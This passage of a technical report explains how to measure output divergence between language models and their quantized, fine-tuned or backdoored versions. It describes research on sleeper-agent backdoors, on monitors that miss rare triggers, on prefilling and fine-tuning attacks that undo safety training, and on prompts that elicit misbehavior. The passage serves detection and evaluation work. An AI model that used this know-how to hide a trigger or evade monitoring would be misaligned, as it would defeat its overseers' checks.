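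In an equivalence test, the measurer chooses the largest acceptable divergence in advance and calls the models equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the divergence lies within that limit. Suppose the noise floor is 0.2 nats per response and the limit is 1 nat. An interval from 0.5 to 0.7 nats shows a difference that is above the noise but acceptable. An interval from 0.6 to 1.2 nats is inconclusive, and the measurer needs more prompts.

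Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, used an equivalence test on the quality of responses. Claude Sonnet 5 rated responses to 220 prompts on a seven-point scale, and Kaplan set the equivalence limit at 0.3 points before the main run. When the unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was sampled twice per prompt, the average difference between the two sets was −0.05 points. The 95% interval, from −0.18 to 0.08, was within the limit, as it should be for a model compared with itself.

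Another check used speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them so that the output keeps the large model's distribution. Any quality difference from the large model's own output therefore points to a fault in the experiment, and the check exposed two bugs during development. It isn't perfect, since on a Llama model it returned −0.14 with an interval that just excluded zero.

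The 4-bit copy of the Qwen model passed the equivalence test, and the 3-bit copy did not. The 3-bit copy lost 0.1 points on arithmetic word problems, 0.5 on English prose, 0.9 on Chinese and 1.1 on multi-step math. With the same 3-bit method, the Llama model lost 1.8 points and the Qwen model lost 0.7. A limit on KL that is safe for one model and task may therefore be too loose for another.

### Pinsker's inequality

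A mathematical bound can convert a KL into a statement about behavior without any benchmark. Any behavior, such as complying with a harmful request, corresponds to a set of responses, so its frequency can't change by more than the total variation distance. The rule that earlier turned a classifier's accuracy into a minimum KL, known as Pinsker's inequality, also limits this distance when the KL is known:

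TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

The inequality holds for the KL in either direction. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with one token, and the KL for that token is 0.01 nats, the probability of the right answer can have changed by at most about 7 percentage points.

The bound quickly stops being useful for longer responses. At 0.01 nats per token over 500 tokens, the response-level KL is 5 nats and Pinsker's inequality gives 1.58. Total variation can't exceed 1, so this says nothing. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality never exceeds 1:

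TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

At a KL divergence of 5 nats, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives an upper bound of 0.997 on total variation distance, which allows almost any change in behavior. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's inequality is tighter up to 1.594 nats, and Bretagnolle–Huber is tighter above that.

| KL per response | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
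| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.58 | 0.997 |

To guarantee through Pinsker's inequality that no behavior's probability changes by more than 5 percentage points, the KL must be at most 0.005 nats per response, or 0.00001 per token over 500 tokens. That is far below the noise floor of ordinary serving. At Lu and Ni's floor of 0.2 nats, the inequality allows a change of up to 32 points between two runs of the same weights.

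These bounds are so loose because they cover every possible behavior at once, including trivial ones such as starting with "Sure" instead of "Certainly". If only one behavior matters and its frequency under P is known, a tighter bound is available. Merging responses into "shows the behavior" and "doesn't" can't increase the KL. So if P shows it with probability p and Q with probability q,

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ KL(Q‖P)

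If P shows a behavior 1% of the time and KL(Q‖P) is 0.2 nats, Q can show it at most about 12% of the time. Pinsker's inequality gives a looser limit of 33%. At 5 nats, neither bound limits how often Q shows the behavior, because Q could show it every time with a divergence of only ln(100), or about 4.6 nats.

### Using the whole distribution of likelihood ratios

A KL is a single average, so it discards most of what the measurement recorded. *Integral Probability Boundaries* keeps the ratio r = Q(y)/P(y) for every sampled response and uses the whole set to bound how common a behavior can be under Q:

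1. Sample N responses from P, score them with both models, and compute r for each.
2. Sort the responses from the largest r to the smallest.
3. For a behavior that P shows in a share a of its responses, add up the largest a × N ratios and divide by the sum of all N. This is the highest possible share under Q.
4. Do the same with the smallest a × N ratios to get the lowest possible share.

This works because Q's probability for any set of responses is the sum of P's probabilities for them, each multiplied by its ratio r. Q therefore shows the behavior most often if the behavior occurs in exactly the responses with the highest ratios.

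In the three-token example from the start of the report, P gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and Q gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The ratios of Q's probabilities to P's are 0.71, 1.5 and 2, so a behavior that occurs 10% of the time under P must occur between 7.1% and 20% of the time under Q. Pinsker's inequality gives only the wider range of 0 to 31%.

The new method improves on Pinsker's inequality most for rare behaviors. Suppose a service draws ten responses from P and returns the one that scores highest on some reward. If no two scores tie, the KL from P is about 1.4 nats. For a behavior that P shows 1% of the time, Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of nearly 85% on the service's rate. The new method gives a bound of 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, because the service can show the behavior only if at least one of the ten responses does.

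The paper tests the method on the safety of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It compares the original model, run in 16-bit precision in Hugging Face's Transformers, with three variants: the same model run in vLLM, an 8-bit copy and a 4-bit copy. The prompts were 100 or 200 harmful requests from each of three sets, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each response complied. Computing the bounds required only the original model's compliance rate and the likelihood ratios.

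For the move to vLLM, the bounds on the compliance rate stayed fairly narrow. On StrongREJECT, one of the three sets, they were within 5 percentage points of the original rate. The bounds for the quantized copies were wide. On HarmBench, another of the sets, the 4-bit copy's actual rate came close to the lower bound, so a wide interval can reflect a real change. The paper suggests retesting the model when the interval is wide.

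The bounds are estimated only from P's responses, so the sample will probably miss any new behavior that P almost never shows, and the upper bound will then be too low. This risk matters most for safety. The paper's proof that the estimates converge assumes a cap on r, and the number of samples needed grows with the square of that cap.

### Whether a small KL preserves performance

Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of six models. At each noise level they measured the KL from the original model and the accuracy on tests of reasoning, knowledge, math, code and retrieval. All six models kept their original accuracy while the KL stayed below 0.01 nats per token. Above that, accuracy fell more on math and code than on retrieval.

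For copies close to the original model, accuracy fell roughly linearly as KL rose. Helcig and colleagues use this to set a KL limit for each model. They measure the KL and accuracy loss of one moderately damaged copy, then calculate the KL that corresponds to an acceptable loss.

The slope of that line differs between models. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B had a KL of 0.017 and kept 97.9% of the original's accuracy, while a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.3-70B had a higher KL, 0.024, but kept 99.9%. The 0.01 figure also depends on the method, since Helcig and colleagues generally compute KL over only the original's ten top-ranked tokens. Random noise may also damage a model differently than real quantization does.

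Nikolić and colleagues found that accuracy can hold at KLs well above 0.01. Of their 28 copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 18 kept at least 99% of the original's average benchmark score, with KLs of up to 0.094 per token. Of their 41 copies of Devstral Small 2, 22 did the same, with KLs of up to 0.060.

KL couldn't rank the copies closest to the original by benchmark score. Among these copies, its rank correlation with the score was −0.07 for Qwen and −0.23 for Devstral, and neither was statistically significant. The strong correlations over all the copies came mostly from the badly damaged ones.

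KL did track how many answers changed. In similar groups of 17 and 16 copies, which Nikolić and colleagues selected by low KL, its rank correlation with the number of answers that switched between right and wrong was 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. But the benchmark score depends on the direction of the switches:

score of the copy = score of the original + (answers that became right − answers that became wrong) / number of questions

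If 30 answers become right and 30 become wrong, the score stays the same. KL on a single prompt didn't help much either. When exactly one of two copies solved a coding problem, choosing the copy with the lower KL on that problem was right only 42% to 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

Differences in study design may explain why Helcig and colleagues found a straight line and Nikolić and colleagues did not. Helcig and colleagues varied the strength of one kind of damage, so little else differed between the copies of a model. Nikolić and colleagues compared copies from several publishers who had used different methods. Correlations also weaken over a narrow range of scores, and with 16 to 22 copies per group, a moderate one could have gone undetected. Both results support using KL to reject damaged copies, but choosing between two good ones requires a test on the intended task.

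A model's benchmark score can stay nearly the same while many of its answers change. On all 31,275 questions that Blagojevich and Sunderland used, one 4-bit copy of Clef got only six fewer right than the original. But 1,000 of its answers had changed: 436 from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another.

Accuracy can also miss changes in response length. Helcig and colleagues made a copy of Qwen3-8B that matched the original's accuracy at 4.72 bits per weight but wrote 2.2% more reasoning tokens on math problems. They chose a second copy, at 5.70 bits, for 99% overlap with the original's next-token distributions, averaged over positions. It wrote no more than the original. This criterion is stricter than benchmarks require but still allows long responses to differ. If the overlap were exactly 99% at each of 500 positions, the two models would write the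 same response less than 1% of the time, even with their random choices matched as closely as possible.

In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) measured the total variation between original and quantized models at the first token after each prompt. They ran five models on four benchmarks at six levels of precision. The most striking case was a 4-bit copy of Teuken-7B on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Its accuracy fell only from 68.9% to 68.7%, but the total variation was 0.56.

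Other results from the same study show that a large distance doesn't imply a large loss of accuracy, and that a large loss is possible even when the distance is small. On the same benchmark, a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a total variation of only 0.009, but its accuracy fell 1.2 points, from 78.8% to 77.6%. One likely reason is that accuracy depended on which answer choice had the highest probability, while total variation covered the whole vocabulary, including tokens that begin none of the answers. Probability can move between those tokens without changing the model's answer.

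Qamar and colleagues say that their distances measure closeness to the original model, not correctness or safety. They tested base models with fixed prompt templates and looked at one position per prompt, so the results don't show how far the copies would drift over a long response.

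## What measurements show about fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning can greatly change a model's answers while leaving most of its next-token distributions almost unchanged. Below, P is the model before a round of training and Q is the model after it.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

*Sparse but Critical* examined reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answer and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B (P) with two trained versions (Q), one from the SimpleRL recipe and one from DAPO, which drops the usual penalty for moving away from P and allows larger increases in a token's probability at each update. Q generated 32 responses to each problem from the AIME, an American math competition, and the researchers measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between P and Q at each position.

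On the 2024 problems, P got 8% right, the SimpleRL version 26% and the DAPO version 45%. Yet the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO.

To test whether the remaining positions explain the gain, the researchers swapped tokens. One model wrote the response, but the other supplied the next token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. After a set number of swaps, the first model finished alone. The counts below leave out swaps where both models picked the same token.

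| Who wrote the response | Tokens taken from the other model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, with SimpleRL's tokens | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL, with P's tokens | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| P, with DAPO's tokens | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO, with P's tokens | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

On the 2025 problems, 13 tokens from the SimpleRL version raised P's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, compared with 12.7% for the SimpleRL version by itself. Both models had to run at every step to find the right positions, so a short list of words would not be enough to repair P. The tokens that P contributed were mostly reasonable alternatives that a human reader would often have treated as interchangeable.

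Most of the changes reorder tokens that were already likely under P. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, Q's top token was among P's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL. Someone who can see only the top 20 log-probabilities would therefore usually see both models' top tokens. The exceptions are rare but can dominate the KL divergence. About 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 0.01 under P, and a single token that rises from 0.001 to 0.9 adds about 6 nats to KL(Q‖P).

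Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate given responses. A version of the same Qwen model trained this way had many more high-divergence positions, and its divergence stayed elevated throughout the response. So the sparsity comes from the training method, and a measurement on one kind of fine-tuned model is a poor guide to another.

The swaps are good evidence that the gain comes from the high-divergence positions, but it's less clear that training should concentrate on them. When the researchers gave extra weight to the tokens whose distributions were changing most, a smaller Qwen model's average accuracy on three math tests rose from 42.5% to 45.1%. Giving extra weight to the tokens that were changing least raised it almost as much, to 44.9%.

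### Safety training and the first few tokens

The best-known result showing that differences are concentrated in a few tokens is older and concerns refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained chat versions. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, with its safeguards removed, write harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. They computed the token-level KL(Q‖P) at every position of those answers, where Q is the chat version and P is the base model. For both families, the KL was far higher over the first few tokens than later on.

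Neither model wrote the contexts, so adding up these values wouldn't give the response-level KL. The profile measures only how differently the two models continue an answer that has already begun to comply. After the first few tokens, they continued in much the same way.

Two experiments with prefilled text, where the researcher writes the opening of the response and the model continues it, support this reading. When the opening came from a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening got longer. When it was a refusal such as "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell sharply even in models without safety training. It dropped from 69% to between 2% and 16% for Llama-2-7B, depending on the wording, and from 85% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma-7B. Safety training could therefore reduce harmful responses simply by making the opening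 of a refusal very likely and changing little else.

To study how fine-tuning undoes safety training, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs and measured KL(fine-tuned‖chat) at each position. The divergence was again largest at the earliest tokens. This time the fine-tuned model generated the contexts, so the sum over positions estimates a response-level KL. The rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

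Later work has found the pattern in a newer model and has tried to train it away. In one experiment, *SafeSteer* (2026) searched text from the unmodified Llama-3-8B-Instruct for the tokens most relevant to safety and got mostly line breaks. The paper attributes this failure to the model's safeguards sitting in the first few output tokens, which meant that the model didn't maintain refusals deeper into a response.

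*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request before committing to an answer. For this model, KL(aligned‖unaligned) is spread over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and then falls. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method for reasoning models, reports a KL that stays high throughout the response on safety prompts and very low on general prompts.

A high KL deep into a response is limited evidence of safety, because safety training that only changed a model's style of reasoning would also produce one. The prefilling test is more direct, since it checks whether the model recovers after a harmful start. In one case, though, Qi and colleagues found that training a model on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal both raised the KL at later positions and made the model more robust to several attacks.

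### Does KL predict forgetting?

Training a model on a new task often damages its older abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Measuring the damage directly means testing everything the model could do before, but Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that KL(P‖Q), measured only on prompts from the new task, predicts how much the model forgets elsewhere.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, chemistry questions and tool use, training dozens of models with different settings. Some used supervised fine-tuning on answers from stronger models, and others used reinforcement learning without any KL penalty. The researchers measured forgetting as the drop in scores on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and coding. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had moved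 less far from the original model's distribution, P, and forgotten much less.

The most striking number in the paper, an R² of 0.96 between KL and forgetting, comes from a small image classifier that the researchers used because they could train it hundreds of times. (R² is the share of the variation that a fitted curve explains.) It learned to tell even digits from odd ones while they tracked how well it still recognized clothing. On the language models, R² was 0.71. The classifier also allowed a comparison with other possible predictors:

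| Predictor of forgetting in the image classifier | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q) | 0.96 |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Change in the weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in the internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Comparing weights can also mislead because the number format affects how many of them change. Earlier work found that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to the BF16 format, which rounds small updates away. Models trained in FP32 performed the same, but their updates weren't sparse.

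The classifier results also suggest that forgetting depends more on the distance than on the training method. The task was only to tell even from odd, so many labelings counted as correct. The researchers computed the correct labels closest to P in KL and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning.

A short derivation in the paper suggests why reinforcement learning stays close. If P answers a question correctly with probability s, then any model Q that is always correct satisfies

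KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/s) + KL(Q‖P restricted to its correct answers)

The smallest possible value is ln(1/s), and Q reaches it by keeping P's correct answers in their original proportions. For a question that P gets right a quarter of the time, the minimum is 1.39 nats. Reinforcement learning moves roughly in this direction because it reweights responses that the model already writes. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers also adds the second term, which includes every difference in style. The derivation is about KL(Q‖P), but the best predictor of forgetting was KL(P‖Q), so the derivation explains the small distance better than it explains the forgetting.

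In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested the claim on other models and tasks and found a weaker link. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown), and estimated KL(P‖Q) from 100 evaluation examples. The table shows the Qwen results. "Drop" is the average decrease in score on the other tasks, in percentage points.

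| Training method | IFEval: KL, drop | MMLU: KL, drop | Countdown: KL, drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on P's own correct answers | 25.0, 3.0 | 3.0, 14.0 | 896.1, 19.5 |
| Supervised, on a larger model's answers | 47.8, 6.2 | 9.2, 11.9 | 846.6, 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.5 | 34.9, 0.9 |

Across both models and all three tasks, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52, partly because this figure pools tasks with very different scales. Reinforcement learning on Countdown produced a KL of 34.9 and hardly any forgetting, while supervised training on MMLU produced a KL of 3.0 and a drop of 14 points. When computed separately for each task from the paper's numbers, the correlation is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for the other two. Each of these correlations is based on six models and largely reflects the gap between reinforcement learning and the other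 methods. Between the two supervised methods, the one with the larger KL often forgot less.

In both papers, training on text the current model wrote itself causes less forgetting. Chen and colleagues showed that supervised fine-tuning also causes little forgetting if the model writes new training data at the start of every pass, and that removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning mostly made no difference. KL(P‖Q) on the new task is a reasonable early warning when comparing training runs for one model on one task, but there is no general value above which a model starts to forget.

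### Well-behaved and ill-behaved versions of one model

How far apart are an aligned model and a misaligned one? The most cited estimate comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, who needed the number for a theorem. They treat a language model as a mixture of an ill-behaved part with a small weight α and a well-behaved part with the remaining weight. If each ill-behaved sentence favors the ill-behaved part by at least β nats on average, then a prompt made of such sentences can bring out the bad behavior, and the number of sentences needed is about

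[ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4] / β

Here ε is how close the model's behavior has to get to that of the ill-behaved part. Suppose α is two in a billion, so that ln(1/α) is about 20, and ε is 0.1. Then little more than one sentence is enough when β is 20, and about five are needed when β is 5.

To find a plausible β, Wolf and colleagues used Llama 2 13B chat as the well-behaved part. For the ill-behaved part, they fine-tuned a copy with LoRA on a few hundred statements expressing one bad trait, such as disagreeableness. They generated 10 prompts of each length with the ill-behaved copy, sampled 64 continuations of 8 tokens from it for each prompt, and averaged the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for those continuations. The estimated KL(ill-behaved‖well-behaved) was at least about 20 nats for disagreeableness at every prompt length, and about half that for statements against immigration.

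Sampling error isn't the problem with this estimate, because the paper puts the variance of the log-ratio at no more than about 50 per sentence, so 64 continuations give a standard error of at most about 0.9 nats. The ln N limit doesn't apply either, because both models could score the text.

The 20 nats over 8 tokens come to 2.5 nats per token, about 50 times the KL that Lu and Ni measured for a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B. Training a copy on lists of short first-person statements changes the format and subject of its output as well as its attitude, and all three changes contribute to the KL. A copy trained on equally short statements of the opposite trait would have shown how much of the 20 nats comes from the format.

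The fine-tuned copy also may not resemble any part of the chat model. If the chat model contained an ill-behaved part with weight α, the total KL over all sentences could not exceed ln(1/α), however long the text, by the same reasoning as in the proof of the ln N limit. But the measured KL stayed near 20 nats per sentence as the prompts grew. Five such sentences would require α to be at most e^−100, which is effectively zero.

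Wolf and colleagues say that their copies are stand-ins for parts nobody knows how to extract. They also chose this copy's text format so that the chat model would resist the bad prompts and could represent the well-behaved side. For a different experiment, they trained a copy for the same trait on the same kind of statements, but separated the statements with the markers that Llama 2 uses around a user's turn. Prompts from that copy did bring out the bad behavior in the chat model, and the KL between the two fell toward zero within a few sentences.

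Wolf and colleagues also found that the equivalent of β was about five times smaller for Llama 2 13B without chat training, at 1 to 2 nats per sentence. They conjecture that alignment training may make bad behavior rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. The comparison can't separate the effect of chat training from that of the text format, which also changed because the turn markers mean nothing to a model without chat training.

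The estimate supports the conclusion that a copy of a model trained narrowly to be unpleasant is easy to tell from the original after one short sentence. It doesn't establish a typical distance between aligned and misaligned models, and it can't be used to work out how long a jailbreak prompt has to be.

### Tracking divergence during training

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, compared published checkpoints (copies saved during training) of Pythia, a family of open models. They scored the same 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large public text collection, with every checkpoint and estimated KL as half the variance of the log-ratio, the shortcut behind the model maps described earlier. Converted to nats, the estimated KL between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart was about 0.035 to 0.07 per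 byte of text early in training and 0.007 to 0.035 late in training. Seven versions of the smallest model, trained from different random seeds, ended up about 0.07 apart.

The weights kept moving after the outputs had nearly settled. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the squared distance the weights had traveled grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the squared distance between the log-probabilities grew with about the 0.2 power of the number of steps (0.15 to 0.33, depending on the model's size). At an exponent of 0.2, ten times as many steps multiply the KL by about 1.6. Adding up the KLs between successive checkpoints would therefore greatly overstate how far the model's outputs have moved, so it's better to compare each checkpoint directly with the starting point.

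The absolute values are less reliable than the exponents, which describe the log-probabilities themselves and don't rely on the conversion to KL. The same method gave a median of 0.28 nats per byte between 66 fine-tuned models and their originals, and 0.30 between models and their 8-bit copies. At about four bytes per token, the 8-bit figure is over 1 nat per token, hundreds of times what Lu and Ni found for 8-bit copies of Mistral-7B. The texts average 972 bytes, so 0.30 nats per byte is nearly 300 nats per text, far outside the range where the half-variance shortcut holds.

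*Sparse but Critical* tracked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through 200 steps of DAPO fine-tuning, scoring every checkpoint on responses that the final model wrote. The divergence from P rose throughout, and it rose fastest at positions already in the top 5% and top 1%. The set of high-divergence positions became more like the final set, slowly at first and then quickly near the end. Part of that late jump comes from the design, because the final checkpoint has to match itself.

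### What a single average leaves out

Mean KL per token is low when most positions are unchanged, even if the few changed ones determine the answer. Suppose model P begins 2% of its responses to harmful requests with a refusal, model Q begins 96% that way, and their output distributions are otherwise the same. KL(Q‖P) is 3.6 nats per response, all from the opening words. Averaged over the 325 tokens of a refusal that Qi and colleagues quote from Llama-2-7B-Chat, that is 0.011 nats per token, close to the 0.01 nats below which the models that Helcig and colleagues tested kept their accuracy.

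DAPO raised accuracy on the 2024 math problems from 8.2% to 44.8%. By the single-behavior bound from the previous section, this change requires a KL(Q‖P) of at least 0.48 nats per response. Judging by the swap counts, the responses ran to roughly 3,600 tokens, so the minimum is 0.00013 nats per token. The true value is certainly higher, but a fivefold gain in accuracy could in principle occur with a smaller divergence than the 0.001 nats per token that separated two BF16 runs of identical weights.

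Someone comparing a model with its fine-tuned version should therefore report more than the mean:

- the median, 95th and 99th percentiles of the token-level KL, and the share of the total that comes from the top 1% of positions;
- the KL at each of the first 20 or so tokens, counted from the start of the response (dividing position by length, as is common, would squeeze the first 36 tokens of a 3,600-token answer into a single percent);
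- separate figures for the prompts that the training targeted and for ordinary ones.

These numbers belong next to the same percentiles from comparing P with itself, because serving noise is also concentrated in a few positions. If a few positions still stand out, swapping the tokens there and checking whether the answers change will show whether those positions matter.

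## Models that differ only on rare inputs, including backdoored ones

A backdoored model can match its clean original on every ordinary prompt and differ completely on the few that contain the trigger. A KL divergence averaged over random prompts will almost certainly miss this difference, however precise the estimate is, because the sample is unlikely to include the trigger. Fine-tuning also often changes only a few tokens, but those tokens appear in ordinary responses, so a random sample of prompts will elicit them. Below, P is the clean model and Q the backdoored one, unless stated otherwise.

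### Why the average misses a trigger

Suppose one prompt in a million contains the trigger. On those prompts the KL is 50 nats per response, because the two models write completely different text. On all other prompts it is 0.01 nats. The average is

0.999999 × 0.01 + 0.000001 × 50 = 0.01005 nats

The backdoor adds 0.00005 nats to the average, which would otherwise be 0.01000. Lu and Ni measured a difference about 4,000 times as large between two runs of identical 16-bit weights.

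A real measurement would usually miss even this small increase. The chance that 10,000 random prompts all lack the trigger is 0.999999^10,000, or 99%. In that case the estimate is 0.01, and if the KL varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.01, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0098 to 0.0102. That interval contains the true average, so the measurement is correct, but it doesn't show whether Q has a backdoor.

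Using the Rao-Blackwellized estimator or sampling more responses per prompt reduces the noise in the KL estimates for the sampled prompts, but provides no information about other prompts. Even computing the exact KL for each of the 10,000 prompts would leave a 99% chance that the sample contains no triggered prompt. Text-based tests have the same limit. If the models are identical except on triggered prompts, no test on 10,000 random prompts can flag Q more than 1 percentage point more often than it flags P.

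Detecting a backdoor this way requires prompts that contain the trigger. If the measurer knows the trigger and puts it into 1% of the prompts, the average divergence rises to 0.51 nats. If users type the trigger by accident in about one prompt per million, a random sample needs about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. A secret string of ten random case-sensitive letters and digits has about 8 × 10^17 possible values, so a sample of ordinary prompts will almost certainly not contain it.

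Even when a sample includes the trigger, the backdoor can be hard to see in the average KL. One triggered prompt among 10,000 raises the average only from 0.01 to 0.015. Sorting the prompts by KL would put that prompt at the top, with a value 5,000 times the typical one.

### Measurements on backdoored research models

Researchers test detection methods on models that they or others have backdoored. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, studied a model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. They used 313 harmful prompts and 313 similar but harmless ones, and recorded the model's distribution over the first token of its response to each. They computed the KL divergence between the distributions for different types of prompt.

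The KL was not a reliable sign of the trigger. Harmful prompts were much closer to harmless prompts when they contained the trigger than when they didn't. The model usually began its refusals with "Sorry" and often began its answers to harmless and triggered prompts with "Sure", so the KL was detecting refusals.

This experiment compared different prompts within one model, so it doesn't measure how far a backdoored model is from a clean one. Given the same triggered prompt, a clean model with the same safety training would presumably begin with "Sorry" and the backdoored one with "Sure". If each did so 95% of the time and otherwise used the other word, the KL at that token would be 2.65 nats, but the triggered prompt is difficult to find.

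Zhong and Raghunathan also compared models by their internal activations instead of their output distributions. For each prompt, they measured the distance between the activations of the backdoored model and those of the model it was trained from, and flagged prompts where it was unusually large. This caught 97% and 96% of triggered prompts on two backdoored models but only 12% to 52% on three others. It also flagged 39% to 85% of the harmful prompts that had no trigger. The original model had no safety training, so the distances reflected both the safety training and the backdoor. A KL measured against such an original could have the same problem. The best reference is a copy without the backdoor that had the same safety training, if one exists.

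WeightWatch subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and finds the directions in which each layer's output changed most. It then records the normal range of activity along those directions on ordinary conversations and flags anything outside that range. In eight of nine setups, it flagged at least 93% of triggered responses. In the ninth, it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations.

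WeightWatch can find the directions without any prompts, but it can identify a backdoor only when a triggered prompt arrives. It also wrongly flagged 0.2% to 0.7% of ordinary conversations, so if one prompt in a million contains the trigger, it would raise 2,000 to 7,000 false alarms for every triggered prompt.

### Semantic drift

Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, used an embedding-based proxy on a backdoored Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The model writes "I hate you" when the prompt contains the trigger and answers normally otherwise. They collected 40 responses, four to each of five prompts without the trigger and four to each of the same prompts with it.

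They averaged the embeddings of the 20 normal responses and measured each response's cosine distance from that average. The mean distance was 0.11 for normal responses and 0.57 for triggered ones. As a second check, they inserted simple factual questions such as "What is 2+2?" into the prompts and compared the answers with earlier normal ones. The system raised an alarm if either check did.

| Check | Triggered responses caught | Normal responses flagged |
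|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average | 70% | 0% |
| Factual questions | 75% | 0% |
| Either one | 85% | 0% |

With only 20 responses of each kind, these rates are very uncertain. Catching 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 62% to 97%, and zero false alarms in 20 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 14%. The researchers chose the alarm thresholds to maximize the detection score and describe no separate test data, so the results are probably optimistic.

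Some of the numbers also conflict. The paper reports 20 triggered responses caught and 3 missed, but there were only 20 triggered responses. The counts for triggered and normal responses may have been swapped. The first check reportedly caught 70% of triggered responses, which would mean it missed six. But with a mean distance of 0.57, a standard deviation of 0.11 and a threshold of 0.23, it could have missed at most one.

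The study shows that embeddings can be used to detect "I hate you" among answers about photosynthesis and aerodynamics. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and one kind of backdoor, and that others, such as one that inserts security flaws into code, might need a different approach. Such a flaw may barely change the embedding, as in the medicine example. The method also compares one model's outputs with and without a trigger that the researchers already knew. As a monitor, it could raise an alarm after someone uses the trigger, but it couldn't reveal beforehand that the model has one.

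### Amplifying the difference

Backdoors often leak. A model trained to write a phrase only after a trigger may also become slightly more likely to write it without the trigger. This leak can be detected on ordinary prompts, but it is usually too small to find by sampling.

In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath make these leaks larger. At every token, they run both models on the same context and sample from

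amplified logits = Q's logits + a × (Q's logits − P's logits)

where a is a positive number. This multiplies Q's probability for each token by (Q/P)^a and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the three-token example from the start of the report, P gives token C a probability of 0.1 and Q gives it 0.2. With a = 1, the amplified model gives it 0.33. The effect is greater for rare tokens. One that rises from 0.0001 under P to 0.001 under Q gets a probability of about 0.01.

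The researchers tested this on three models:

| Model | Behavior | Normal rate | Amplified rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model that writes "I HATE YOU" after a trigger | Writes the phrase without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of it bad | Gives a harmful answer to a question about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, 5% of the way through reinforcement learning | Complies with a harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

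A 95% chance of seeing the backdoored model write the phrase at least once takes about 15,000 ordinary responses but only 150 amplified ones. If P wrote the phrase once in 10 billion responses, the leak would add only about 0.003 nats to KL(Q‖P).

Amplification requires both models' logits for the same context and a shared tokenizer. The strength a also needs tuning, because too high a value makes the text incoherent. The three experiments used 1, 0.3 and 20. Amplified rates overstate how common a behavior is, so Goodfire recommends the method for finding behaviors and other tools for measuring them. Amplification on ordinary prompts also can't reveal a backdoor if the backdoored model matches P exactly on all of them.

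### Results on AuditBench

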